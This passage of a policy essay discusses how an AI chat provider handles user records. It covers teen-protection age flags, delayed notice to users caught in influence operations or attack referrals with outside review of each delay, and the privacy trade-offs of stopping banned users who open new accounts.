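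Age is another exception, because it affects answers on so many subjects. The assistant needs a record that teen protections are on, but it doesn't need the topics and late-night use that led to the prediction that the user is a teenager.

Appeals are harder to arrange. People can contest only the records they know about, but telling an influence operation how OpenAI caught it would help it avoid detection next time. Someone planning an attack who learns of a referral might hide the plan better or act sooner. In such cases, a provider could delay telling users if an outside reviewer checks each delay and can end it. Neither reason justifies a delay when the record is a wrong age or a novelist's paused account.

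The division also does nothing about users who open a second account, as Van Rootselaar did, because the record is tied to the first. To follow the person, a provider would need something like a verified phone number or ID from everyone, including the vast majority who have never threatened anybody. That would take away the anonymity that helps some frightened people ask for help. A more limited system could compare new accounts with a short list of people banned for serious threats and immediately discard the comparison data for everyone who doesn't match, though it would still miss a banned user who borrowed a friend's phone.
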